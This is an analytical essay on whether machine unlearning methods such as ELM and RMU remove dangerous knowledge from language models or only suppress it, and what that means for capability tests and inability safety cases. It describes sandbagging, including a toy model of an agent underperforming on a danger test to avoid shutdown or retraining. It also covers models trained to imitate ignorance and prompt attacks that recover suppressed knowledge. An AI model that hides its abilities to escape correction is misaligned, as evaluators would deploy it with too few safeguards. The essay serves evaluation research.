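# Trained imitation of ignorance in language models, and what it means for dangerous-capability tests and inability safety cases

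## Why a low score can mean three different things

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and researchers asked how that right could apply to a model already trained on thousands of people's records. Deleting the whole model over one request seemed excessive, and retraining it after every request would cost too much.

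Unlearning gained another use with language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from an enormous amount of public text, some of which concerns dangerous viruses or ways to break into computers. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a sturdier safeguard, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model does not have. That is a good argument if unlearning removes the knowledge, but it is not obvious that it does, or that a tester could tell.

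### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out the steps for cyber risk. Evaluators begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. They turn this scenario into proxy tasks they can score, such as exercises in breaking into a practice system. Then they run the AI model on the tasks and compare its results with those of people of known skill. If the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in the field, the developer has grounds to say that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

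Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". They observe that developers largely rely on such arguments, openly or not, to vouch for current systems. An inability argument can also be the core of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

A score can therefore affect which safeguards a model gets. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers widely use these evaluations to trigger safety plans, and that an underestimate could lead them to deploy a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Conversely, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could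 give serious help with weapons. A convincingly low score would let a developer rule that out.

In research on unlearning, the low score usually comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, built by Li and colleagues. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts checked each one. The questions are a proxy because a public exam on real weapons would help attackers. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withdrawn as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

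Pure guessing scores 25%. Unlearning lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues reason that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", but add that a high score does not make a model unsafe. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses lower WMDP accuracy as the measure of success.

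*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains why a score near 25% looks like ignorance, using tests that psychologists give to patients who may be faking an impairment. On a forced-choice test, a patient who cannot answer will score at chance, while one who scores far below chance must have recognised the right answers in order to avoid them. By this reasoning, a model that doesn't know the answers should score 25%. But a model that imitates ignorance well would get the same score, and some unlearning methods are designed to produce it by pushing the model toward the responses of a novice.

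### Removal, suppression and sandbagging

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" now covers two very different goals. Targeted removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can find a fact in the weights and delete it, so the reference method is to delete the data and train a new model. Targeted suppression leaves the learned material in place and makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for generative AI do suppression, and Bogen and colleagues think these methods are more like ordinary behavioural training than forgetting.

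A model can infer the content of a document deleted from its training data by generalising from the documents that remain. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey because its training data included people's own photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model might work out the formula of a toxic molecule from school chemistry.

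For a safety evaluator, then, what matters is whether the knowledge is gone, and deleting some documents does not settle that. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the unlearning process. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

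I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949, and train and unlearn a model there too. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. If they do, the fact is still in there somewhere, however badly the model answers. (The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from other facts.) A rougher working version is that removed knowledge costs about as much to regain as it cost to learn.

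Now take a model that has gone through unlearning and scores about 25% on WMDP. There are three candidate explanations:

- Removal: the knowledge is no longer in the weights.
- Suppression: the knowledge is still in the weights, and training keeps it out of the answers. The model has no motive and need not register that anyone is testing it.
- Strategic sandbagging: the model could answer, and underperforms because of what a high score would lead to.

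A model can suppress knowledge without a motive for hiding it, and Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) show how in *SoK*, a survey of the field. A common unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs the usual training objective in reverse on the material to forget. It was designed to erase that material, but the objective rewards more error whenever the material is in the prompt, and a model can satisfy it by learning to recognise the material. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three sets of synthetic data: one for the model to forget, one for it to keep, and one it had never seen. The three sets start out with similar internal representations. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen data are still close together, while the "forgotten" data is far from both. A model that had forgotten the material would presumably treat it like the never-seen data. This model has instead learned to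 recognise it, and when it does, as Ren and colleagues put it, "the model simulates ignorance".

Strategic sandbagging also requires some awareness of the test and a stake in the result. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models when it would benefit an agent. The agent earns points for dangerous actions over 50 test rounds. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can collect points unsupervised for a further period. Its most dangerous action earns an average of 78.4 points a round, so taking that action throughout the test would earn about 3,900 points. With the threshold at 200, the best policy is to switch early to an action worth 2.4 points a round. The longer the period after release, the more the agent gains by holding back. This toy model assumes the misaligned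 motive rather than finding one in a real system, but it shows that a capable agent with that motive would score just below the danger threshold.

The literature does not sharply separate suppression from sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues define sandbagging broadly, as a model concealing its true capabilities, and warn that developers could instil it by mistake through "shallow unlearning techniques". Suppression can therefore count as sandbagging under their definition. The strict sense of sandbagging requires a motive, and this requirement is worth keeping because a model with a motive may behave differently once the test is over.

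### What each explanation predicts

| | Answers | Internal activity | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Near chance, however one asks | No trace of the answer | Slow return, at about the price of first learning |
| Suppression | Near chance on familiar kinds of question, perhaps better on unusual ones | The answer may survive in inner layers | Quick return, even of facts that the new training leaves out |
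| Strategic sandbagging | Low when the model takes the question for a danger test, higher elsewhere | The answer survives, perhaps with signs of deception | Quick return, unless the model resists the training |

From a model's answers alone, testers can tell the three cases apart only when the imitation of ignorance is imperfect. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in a position paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", cite several studies in which a paraphrase, another language or a jailbreak brought back supposedly forgotten content. But testers can't count on such slips, and better training would make them rarer.

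The psychologists' trick does not help much either. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on purpose on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. Across twelve combinations of model and subject, no score fell significantly below chance. The instruction had little effect on two models. The third, Llama-3-8B, concentrated its answers on options E and F regardless of which option was correct, and its lowest score was 15.6%. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely option, two of the models dropped well below chance, one of them to 2.4% in economics. So those two could avoid right answers, but did not do so when told to underperform. Larger models may behave differently. *Propensities Please* (2026) adds that underperformance is relative to the model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

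Looking inside the model is more promising. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that silence in the output is compatible with full information inside. A language model's last step converts its hidden state, the list of numbers that its inner layers have computed, into one score for each possible next word. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and softmax ignores any constant that one adds to all the scores alike. Suppose that some direction in the hidden state adds nearly the same amount to every word's score, and let ε measure how far it departs from doing so exactly. Then the sensitive information S that leaks along this direction into the output Z, given the context C, obeys

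I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ),

where μ is the average position along the direction for each value of S. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound too, and ε does not appear in it. Set ε to zero and the leak stops, while the hidden state keeps everything.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then looked for this in practice by training small decoders to read answers out of each layer and testing them on held-out questions. One unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's stag party, but a decoder three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, substantial information survived unlearning that looked successful from the model's outputs. They also propose a method that trains against such decoders. It held up better than competing methods, so they do not think the problem is hopeless.

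Failing to decode knowledge from a model is weaker evidence about what it knows than succeeding. Li and colleagues trained simple linear decoders on their unlearned models, got barely better than chance, and took this as a sign that unlearning had not merely masked the knowledge. Deeb and Roger reply that knowledge can sit in the weights without showing up in the activations that such decoders read. They note that decoders also fail on models unlearned with RMU, a method from the same WMDP project, but jailbreaks work on those models.

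Evaluators can test for strategic sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. If the model lacks the ability, the noise should only make it perform worse. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that a sandbagging model may improve at first, because the noise can disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability.

Further training most clearly distinguishes removal from the other two explanations. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, some 300 million tokens (word fragments), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. This level of resistance is roughly what to expect when the knowledge is really absent. Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some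 of the seemingly forgotten facts and test it on others that are unrelated to them. If the other facts come back too, the retraining cannot have taught them, so the model must have still had them. Quick recovery does not distinguish suppression from sandbagging, though, because both leave the knowledge in place.

### What a low score does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes the problem plain. The odds between two explanations after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each explanation predicted that evidence. Here is an example with invented numbers, purely for illustration. Suppose removal and suppression are equally likely beforehand, and each gives a low score 95% of the time. Then

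odds after the test = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.95 / 0.95) = 1.

The odds remain even. Asking more questions does not help if the imitation is equally good on all of them, because each answer multiplies the odds by one, and doing that four thousand times leaves them unchanged.

A low score is good evidence that unlearning changed the model, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 20% chance that unlearning failed and the model still answers freely, and 40% each to removal and suppression. If a failed attempt yields a low score only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the probability of failure to about 1% and raises removal and suppression to about 49% each. The score also doesn't make sandbagging more likely relative to removal, so an evaluator who considered sandbagging a remote possibility before the test should still consider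 it one afterwards.

A test is more informative when the expected result differs between explanations. If quick recovery under retraining has a 90% chance under suppression and a 5% chance under removal (these numbers are also invented), observing quick recovery moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favor of suppression over removal.

For the usual unlearning methods, starting with even odds that the knowledge was removed rather than suppressed probably overestimates removal. Several 2026 papers, including *RepSelect* and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, describe current unlearning as easy to reverse or as closer to suppression. If a model never trained on the material, the starting odds should strongly favor real ignorance. In both cases, an evaluator can learn more from the model's training history than from its score.

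### Why an open refusal is easier to deal with

A model can also withhold information by refusing to answer, but a refusal is visible in the transcript. An evaluator who reads "I can't help with that" knows that the test has measured a policy. The refusal doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, since a model can decline to discuss a subject it knows nothing about. But the evaluator won't mistake it for a wrong answer, and the clear next step is to get past the refusal and test again.

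The format of a test can often separate refusal from ignorance. Li and colleagues score WMDP by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. Refusal isn't one of the options, so a model that would decline in conversation can still reveal which answer it favours. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a related experiment on models that handle images as well as text. When the knowledge-targeting part of the training was left out, the model still refused reliably, but forced-choice questions showed weaker forgetting. Imitated ignorance is harder to detect because it also affects the choice among the four letters. Training a model to reply "I don't know" falls between refusal and imitated ignorance. Yoon and colleagues class it as refusal, although the reply reads like ignorance.

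### A strong thesis and a weak one

Ren and colleagues argue that in many deployments it may be enough to suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it from the weights, provided it stays out of the answers under the expected conditions of use. Bogen and colleagues likewise think that suppression is often what interested parties want. This seems right for a model that people can reach only through a company's own service, which can also filter and monitor. It is much less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Relying on suppression also limits what the developer can claim, because an inability argument requires that the model be unable to do the harmful thing with every safeguard gone, and suppression is itself a safeguard. A developer who relies on it should say so and show how much effort it takes to undo.

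Training a model to imitate ignorance may undermine behavioural tests, which use only the finished model's outputs, without examining its internals or training it further. The strong thesis is that this training makes such tests worthless as evidence that the knowledge is gone. The weak thesis is that it makes them insufficient, because they can still expose a poor imitation but passing them cannot establish that the knowledge was removed.

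The strong thesis requires an imitation of ignorance that holds up under every prompt an evaluator could reasonably try, so each paraphrase or jailbreak that recovers the knowledge is evidence against the thesis. The weak thesis requires only a model that passes a serious set of behavioural tests with its knowledge intact. The clearest candidate is a model whose outputs closely match those of a model that never saw the material, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that even such a match does not guarantee robust unlearning.

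## Erasure of Language Memory: training a model to answer like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model directly to look ignorant, whereas most unlearning methods make a model look ignorant only as a side effect of something else, such as running the training objective in reverse. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024; published at NeurIPS 2025), Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues use a model's own predictions to estimate how a novice would continue a text on a dangerous subject, then train the model to continue it that way. If a model can pass a serious set of behavioural tests for ignorance with its knowledge intact, a method like ELM is a likely way to produce such a model.

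### What counts as success

Gandikota and colleagues judge an erased model mainly by three standards. Innocence means the model shows no trace of the unwanted knowledge. They check this with the WMDP questions and with probes, small decoders trained on the model's internal activity. Specificity means the model keeps its other abilities, which they check mainly with MMLU. Seamlessness means the model still writes fluent text when someone brings up the erased subject. On the project's website, they write that the model should "act like it has never heard of it" rather than produce gibberish.

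A company that sells a chatbot has an ordinary reason to want seamlessness, since it does not want the chatbot to print strings of punctuation whenever a customer's question comes near an erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues also criticise older methods for changing a model's internals without any clear idea of how the result should behave, which is a fair criticism. ELM at least starts from a description of the intended behaviour. But that description only covers what the model writes, so a model that learned the subject and imitates one that didn't would satisfy it as well as a model that never learned the subject.

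### From novice and expert to a training target

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these along a text X gives the probability of the whole text, P(X). If a sentence c comes before the text, the probabilities change. After "Here is a text about biology", a chapter of a biology textbook becomes more likely and an article about finance less likely. Write P(X | c) for the probability of the text after that opening. Bayes' rule turns this around:

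P(c | X) = P(X | c) · P(c) / P(X).

The left side is the probability that a text like X belongs after the opening c, as implied by the model's predictions. A model that only predicts text can therefore also classify it.

ELM uses two openings. One of them, c₋, attributes the text to a specialist in bioweapons. The other, c₊, attributes it to a novice who knows nothing about them. The trained model should favour text that the original model would classify as the novice's. Gandikota and colleagues therefore multiply the original probability by the ratio of the two classifications, raised to a power η (the Greek letter eta):

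P_target(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling until they add up to one. Putting Bayes' rule into the top and bottom of the ratio cancels P(X) and leaves

P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X) = [P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋)] · [P(c₊) / P(c₋)].

The last factor is the same for every text, so it disappears in the rescaling. What remains contains only quantities that a language model can compute:

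P_target(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋)]^η.

In practice ELM applies the formula one token at a time. For a possible next token x after the text so far, s,

P_target(x | s) ∝ P(x | s) · [P(x | c₊, s) / P(x | c₋, s)]^η.

(Rescaling at every token is not quite the same as rescaling once over all possible texts, but nobody can list all possible texts.) The calculation takes three runs of the original model over the same passage: one with no opening, one with the novice's and one with the expert's. A token gains probability if it is more likely after the novice's opening than after the expert's, and loses probability if it is less likely. Where the two runs agree, as they mostly will on words like "the", the ratio is one and nothing changes. The power η sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the target is the original model.

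### An invented example

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Harry Potter's owl is named" with one of three tokens: Hedwig, the correct answer; Archimedes, an owl from a different story; or Fluffy, which someone who had not read the books might guess. The calculation below uses invented starting probabilities and η = 1.

| Token | Original | Expert | Novice | Original × novice / expert | Target |
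|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.16 |
| Archimedes | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| Fluffy | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.071 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 1.671, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The model used to output "Hedwig" four times out of five, and its target probability for that word is now about one in six.

That is lower than the novice's 0.30 and the one in three that a blind guess would give. The target equals the novice's distribution only if the original model answers exactly like the expert, because then the two cancel. Here the original gives Hedwig a slightly lower probability than the expert does, so the target falls below the novice's probability. A higher power lowers it further, to about 0.01 with η = 2.

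Gandikota and colleagues chose η = 500 after trying a range of settings. With that exponent, the formula puts nearly all the probability on Fluffy, the token with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability, because even a ratio of 1.01 becomes about 145 when raised to the 500th power. So "answer like a novice" only loosely describes the training target, which rewards whatever most distinguishes a novice from an expert and may be quite unlike what a real novice would say. Gandikota and colleagues concede that the resulting text sometimes lacks coherence and that their change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

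The example also shows that computing the target uses the knowledge ELM is supposed to erase. In the expert column, the original model gives Hedwig a probability of 0.90 only because it has learned the owl's name. If it had never seen the books, the expert's opening would hardly change its guesses. The ratios would be close to one, so training toward the target would barely change the model.

This makes it hard to see how ELM could meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, under which the final weights must not depend on the right answer. Suppose the author had named the owl Archimedes. The expert would then favour Archimedes, and training would push that name down instead. The two trained models would differ in a predictable way, and someone who examined them closely enough might work out the owl's real name from the name that training pushed down. This may be impossible in practice,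 and a model that gave all three names equal odds would not reveal the answer, but nothing in the method keeps the right answer from influencing the new weights. This does not prove that the finished model still has the knowledge, since a student model may not learn everything its teacher knows.

### Three losses and a small adapter

Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the target. The erase loss measures the mismatch on passages about the dangerous subject, using cross-entropy, which is the sum over all tokens of

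−P_target(x) · log P_trained(x).

This sum is smallest when the two distributions are equal. In the owl example it starts at about 1.85 and can't go below about 0.90. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters each for biology, and 1,000 for cybersecurity.

Training on the erase loss alone would ruin the model. To prevent this, the retain loss has the same form but uses unrelated text, with the original model's probabilities as its target. When Gandikota and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B without the retain loss, its WMDP biology score fell to 24.3%, which would suggest complete forgetting, but its MMLU score fell to 23.6%, so the model had lost general knowledge too. When they left out the erase loss instead, the biology score stayed at 64.8%.

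The third loss is for fluency. Without it, Zephyr-7B still scored near chance on the questions but wrote gibberish when a prompt touched on the erased subject. To prevent this, the original model writes practice replies under the target formula, and the ELM model trains on them token by token. The total is a weighted sum:

L_total = λ₁ · L_erase + λ₂ · L_retain + λ₃ · L_fluency.

Gandikota and colleagues say that the ideal is to mimic a model that never came across the concept. But before each practice reply, according to their appendix, they insert a stock line that calls the subject harmful and proposes something more fun, and they train the model on what comes after it. The trained model tends to acknowledge the subject and change the topic. Someone who had never heard of a subject would have no reason to call it harmful, so this part of the training moves from imitating ignorance toward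 refusal. The larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, stayed fluent without being trained on the practice replies. Gandikota and colleagues take this to mean that larger models classify text more precisely.

ELM freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters on some early layers (layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr-7B). An adapter changes a layer's weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. Gandikota and colleagues used a rank of 4, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 32,768 adjustable numbers, about 0.2% of the almost 17 million in the matrix itself. They chose early layers because previous research had traced the recall of facts to the early and middle parts of the network. Training the layers without the limit on rank lowered the biology score further, to 25.4%, but also lowered the MMLU score to 45.2%.

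Such a small correction probably doesn't delete everything a model has learned about a broad subject. ELM could plausibly work without deleting each fact, by disabling the step at which the model looks facts up, but that would be suppression because the facts would still be in the model.

### The scores

ELM works well on the tests that Gandikota and colleagues set, across models of quite different sizes. The table shows percent accuracy before and after erasure using all three losses.

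| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

Dropping the fluency loss from the two larger models improved their biology scores slightly, to 32.7% and 32.1%. In all three models, ELM removed 85% to 88% of the biology score above the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered MMLU scores by about two points. The larger models still score about eight points above chance. This may reflect leftover knowledge, or it may be what a bright novice would get by ruling out implausible options. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

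The ELM models also resisted attack. Gandikota and colleagues ran an automated search for strings of characters that would make a model answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded on the original models within 200 steps, but had not succeeded on the ELM models after more than 5,000.

A developer arguing that a model is incapable could present all of this evidence in good faith, including a near-random score, a model that otherwise performs normally, and a failed attack.

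### What an erased model writes

One test question is how a difference between two families of viruses affects their use in vaccine development. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B begins its answer with "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant. But again, vaccine development is very crucial." This reads like a student filling the page without having done the reading. The output then describes the subject as sounding too dangerous to pursue and starts to suggest something else.

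The second half reveals the imitation, and other sample answers do so more plainly. A question about a viral protein's role in cancer gets a rambling reply that turns to video games and includes speculation about what "the novice writer" knows, which looks like a leftover from the training prompt. A question about hacking software gets a remark about leaving a hazardous topic for a more pleasant one. Anyone reading these replies would suspect that the developer had altered the model.

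So ELM is only partly seamless, at least in these samples. Its text is grammatical, but it does not read like the writing of an ordinary person who lacks the knowledge. However, the WMDP score depends only on which of four letters the ELM model chooses, and its choices look like guesses.

### How RMU reaches the same score

The natural comparison is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, from the WMDP project. RMU works on a model's internal activity and has no target for its answers. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write its forgetting objective as the average, over dangerous texts x, of

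‖M(x) − c · v‖².

M(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is a fixed vector of random numbers, and c scales v. Training makes this distance small, so dangerous text produces the same random vector regardless of its content. A second term keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to their original values.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that if every token of the dangerous text really reached the same vector, later layers would receive the same input for different questions and would have to answer them alike. In practice, RMU seems to work more like a switch. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as highly sensitive to keywords. Once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the internal activity for all the tokens that follow. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) relays a similar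 suggestion, that part of RMU's effect comes from recognising a harmful prompt and then adding a large vector that drowns out the existing signal. Both accounts fit suppression better than removal, because the overwritten signal could only come from knowledge still in the weights.

An evaluator could hardly tell RMU from ELM by their results on the WMDP biology questions, but the two methods look different in almost every other way. The table compares the RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr-7B. The share of answers in the right format comes from *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), and the rest comes from Gandikota and colleagues.

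| What the evaluator checks | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology score | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| Reverse perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Answers in the right format | 40% | 90% |
| Probes on ordinary questions | Near chance | Near chance |
| Size of internal activations | Abnormal through all layers | Abnormal in early layers, normal from the middle on |

Reverse perplexity measures how poorly a separate model, Llama3.1-8B, predicts the text that the erased model wrote. A value of 10.9 means that predicting each next token was, on average, about as hard as picking from 11 equally likely ones. The original Zephyr-7B scores 6.0. RMU scores 24.8, and its text is obviously garbled. Chen and colleagues print an RMU model's reply to a question about why certain viruses keep circulating, and it consists of little more than "and", "around" and stray punctuation.

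The measure is flawed because it rewards predictable text, even when that text is nonsense. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the targets of both the erase and fluency losses with random ones, the model repeated one meaningless word over and over, yet it scored 9.5, better than the full method in the same comparison. RMU also scored better than ELM on Llama3-8B-Instruct (3.0 against 7.4), although RMU had only reduced that model's biology score to 46.2%.

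Garbled text doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything, either. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that an early attempt at RMU on the small model GPT-2 raised perplexity, but the model still answered every question in the forget set correctly. Nearly all of the change was at the first position of the text.

The format of the answers is more revealing. Jang and colleagues count an answer as properly formatted if the model's next token is exactly A, B, C or D. The RMU model managed this 40% of the time, and within those answers its accuracy was about 40%, well above chance. They credited every malformed answer with 25%, as if the model had guessed. The overall score is then roughly

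0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

A score of about 30%, which looked like ignorance, therefore included a set of answers in which some knowledge seemed to survive, though perhaps those were just the easier questions. An evaluator reading the raw answers would see that most were malformed and could ask about the rest. The ELM model gave a clean letter 90% of the time and was right about 30% of the time, so its answers contain no comparable set. For most methods, reading the model's preference among the four letters directly, instead of waiting for it to write one, gave much the same accuracy. This suggests that neither model was favoring the correct letter and then writing something else.

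The probes were also near chance for both methods at every layer. Only the size of the internal activations still distinguishes the two methods. Dangerous text produces activations of unusual size in the early layers of both models. With RMU, the activations remain unusual through the last layer, and Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this spoils its text. With ELM, they return to their usual size in the middle layers, so an evaluator who examines only the later layers, or only the output, would find nothing unusual.

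### Why seamlessness makes a test harder to read

Gibberish, like an open refusal, doesn't look like plain ignorance, so a careful tester would try other prompts or ask how the developer had altered the model.

ELM avoids the gibberish that RMU produces, which makes the model more pleasant to use but also removes the tester's easiest evidence of an intervention. Suppose that an honestly ignorant model gives a malformed answer 10% of the time (an invented figure). An RMU model does so 60% of the time, so by Bayes' rule each malformed answer multiplies the odds of an RMU-style intervention over honest ignorance by six. An ELM model gives malformed answers 10% of the time, the same as the imagined ignorant model, so a malformed answer leaves the odds of an ELM-style intervention over honest ignorance unchanged.

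Gandikota and colleagues wanted to make a safe model that was still pleasant to use, not to fool anyone, and they published the method, code and trained models. But their intention doesn't change the method's effect on a test. A developer who chooses an unlearning method for low WMDP scores, high MMLU scores and fluent text will tend to pick the one whose results look most like real ignorance, whether or not it removes more knowledge than the others.

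### Looking for traces of unlearning

Even if the answers look normal, an evaluator might be able to tell that someone has altered the model. Several studies have tried to detect alterations made with other methods, but none of the four below tested ELM.

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish an original model from its unlearned version. They used four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO (Negative Preference Optimization, which treats the text to forget as examples of bad answers). On questions about the erased subject, classifiers that saw only the model's output text detected RMU at least 90% of the time. On unrelated questions, their accuracy depended on the model. It was 96% for Yi-34B but only 54% for Zephyr-7B, barely better than chance. Classifiers given the activations just before the output were at least 98% accurate for every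 model, even on unrelated questions. NPO was easy to detect from the text alone because it damages the model's writing on all subjects.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to ELM. ELM mostly avoids the obvious sign, a burst of incoherent text, but a classifier could easily learn to detect ELM's tendency to change the subject, at least in small models. These classifiers also need examples from both versions of a model, and they did not always transfer to other models. One trained on Zephyr-7B recognised RMU in Yi-34B 99% of the time, while one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guess on the other three models.

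In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare a modified model's weights with the original's, find the main directions in which they changed, and flag prompts that produce unusually strong or weak activity along those directions. This caught 36% of replies on erased topics in an RMU model, 95% in a model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, and 91% in a model that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. False alarms stayed below 2%. The Harry Potter model is the most relevant to ELM because it too writes fluently about what it has supposedly forgotten. (Gandikota and colleagues found that it still answered 58.6% of multiple-choice questions about the books correctly, against 38.3% for an ELM version.) Fluent text, then, does not prevent detection from the weights. ELM might even be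 easy to detect this way, since a rank-4 adapter can change each matrix in only four directions, but this would need testing.

Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations on the first few tokens of random web text before and after training. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model. The study covers 33 specially trained models, none of which had undergone unlearning. In its experiments, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. ELM's retain loss also uses unrelated text, so ELM's traces may be faint.

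These three methods mainly show that a developer changed the model, which a developer making a safety case would presumably say anyway. An evaluator also needs to know whether the knowledge is still there. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tests for this with a technique adapted from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method takes questions that the model answers correctly and averages the difference between the model's internal activity at the right option and at the wrong ones. This gives a direction that represents recognition. On a new question, the option furthest along that direction is the one the model seems to recognise.

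The test worked on models that were hiding answers. It identified the right option 85% of the time in a model trained to sandbag, and 93% of the time in one that needed a password to show its ability. It scored lower on a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model, at 63% of the concealed questions, but still far above the 34% it scored on questions the model didn't know. After RMU, recognition on WMDP questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. Dingeto concludes that RMU erases knowledge that the other models keep but conceal.

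This is the best evidence of the four that inspection can separate hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, but Dingeto acknowledges its limits. The test cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. A model can also be trained to evade the test, as Dingeto showed by building one. "Erased" here means only that no prompt, password or trigger brings the ability back, and Dingeto accepts that further training might.

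### Whether the knowledge is gone

ELM does not meet even that mild standard. Jang and colleagues found that an irrelevant change to the prompt raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B on the biology questions to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the change recovered roughly three quarters of the lost accuracy. The change carried no information about biology, so the answers must already have been in the model. ELM versions of the other models in the study also recovered some accuracy.

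Probes also read the answers from the ELM model with high accuracy on the altered questions, though they had found nothing useful on ordinary ones. This supports Deeb and Roger's warning about decoders that find nothing. The probes would be expected to fail on ordinary questions if suppression acts early in the network and keeps the answer from forming.

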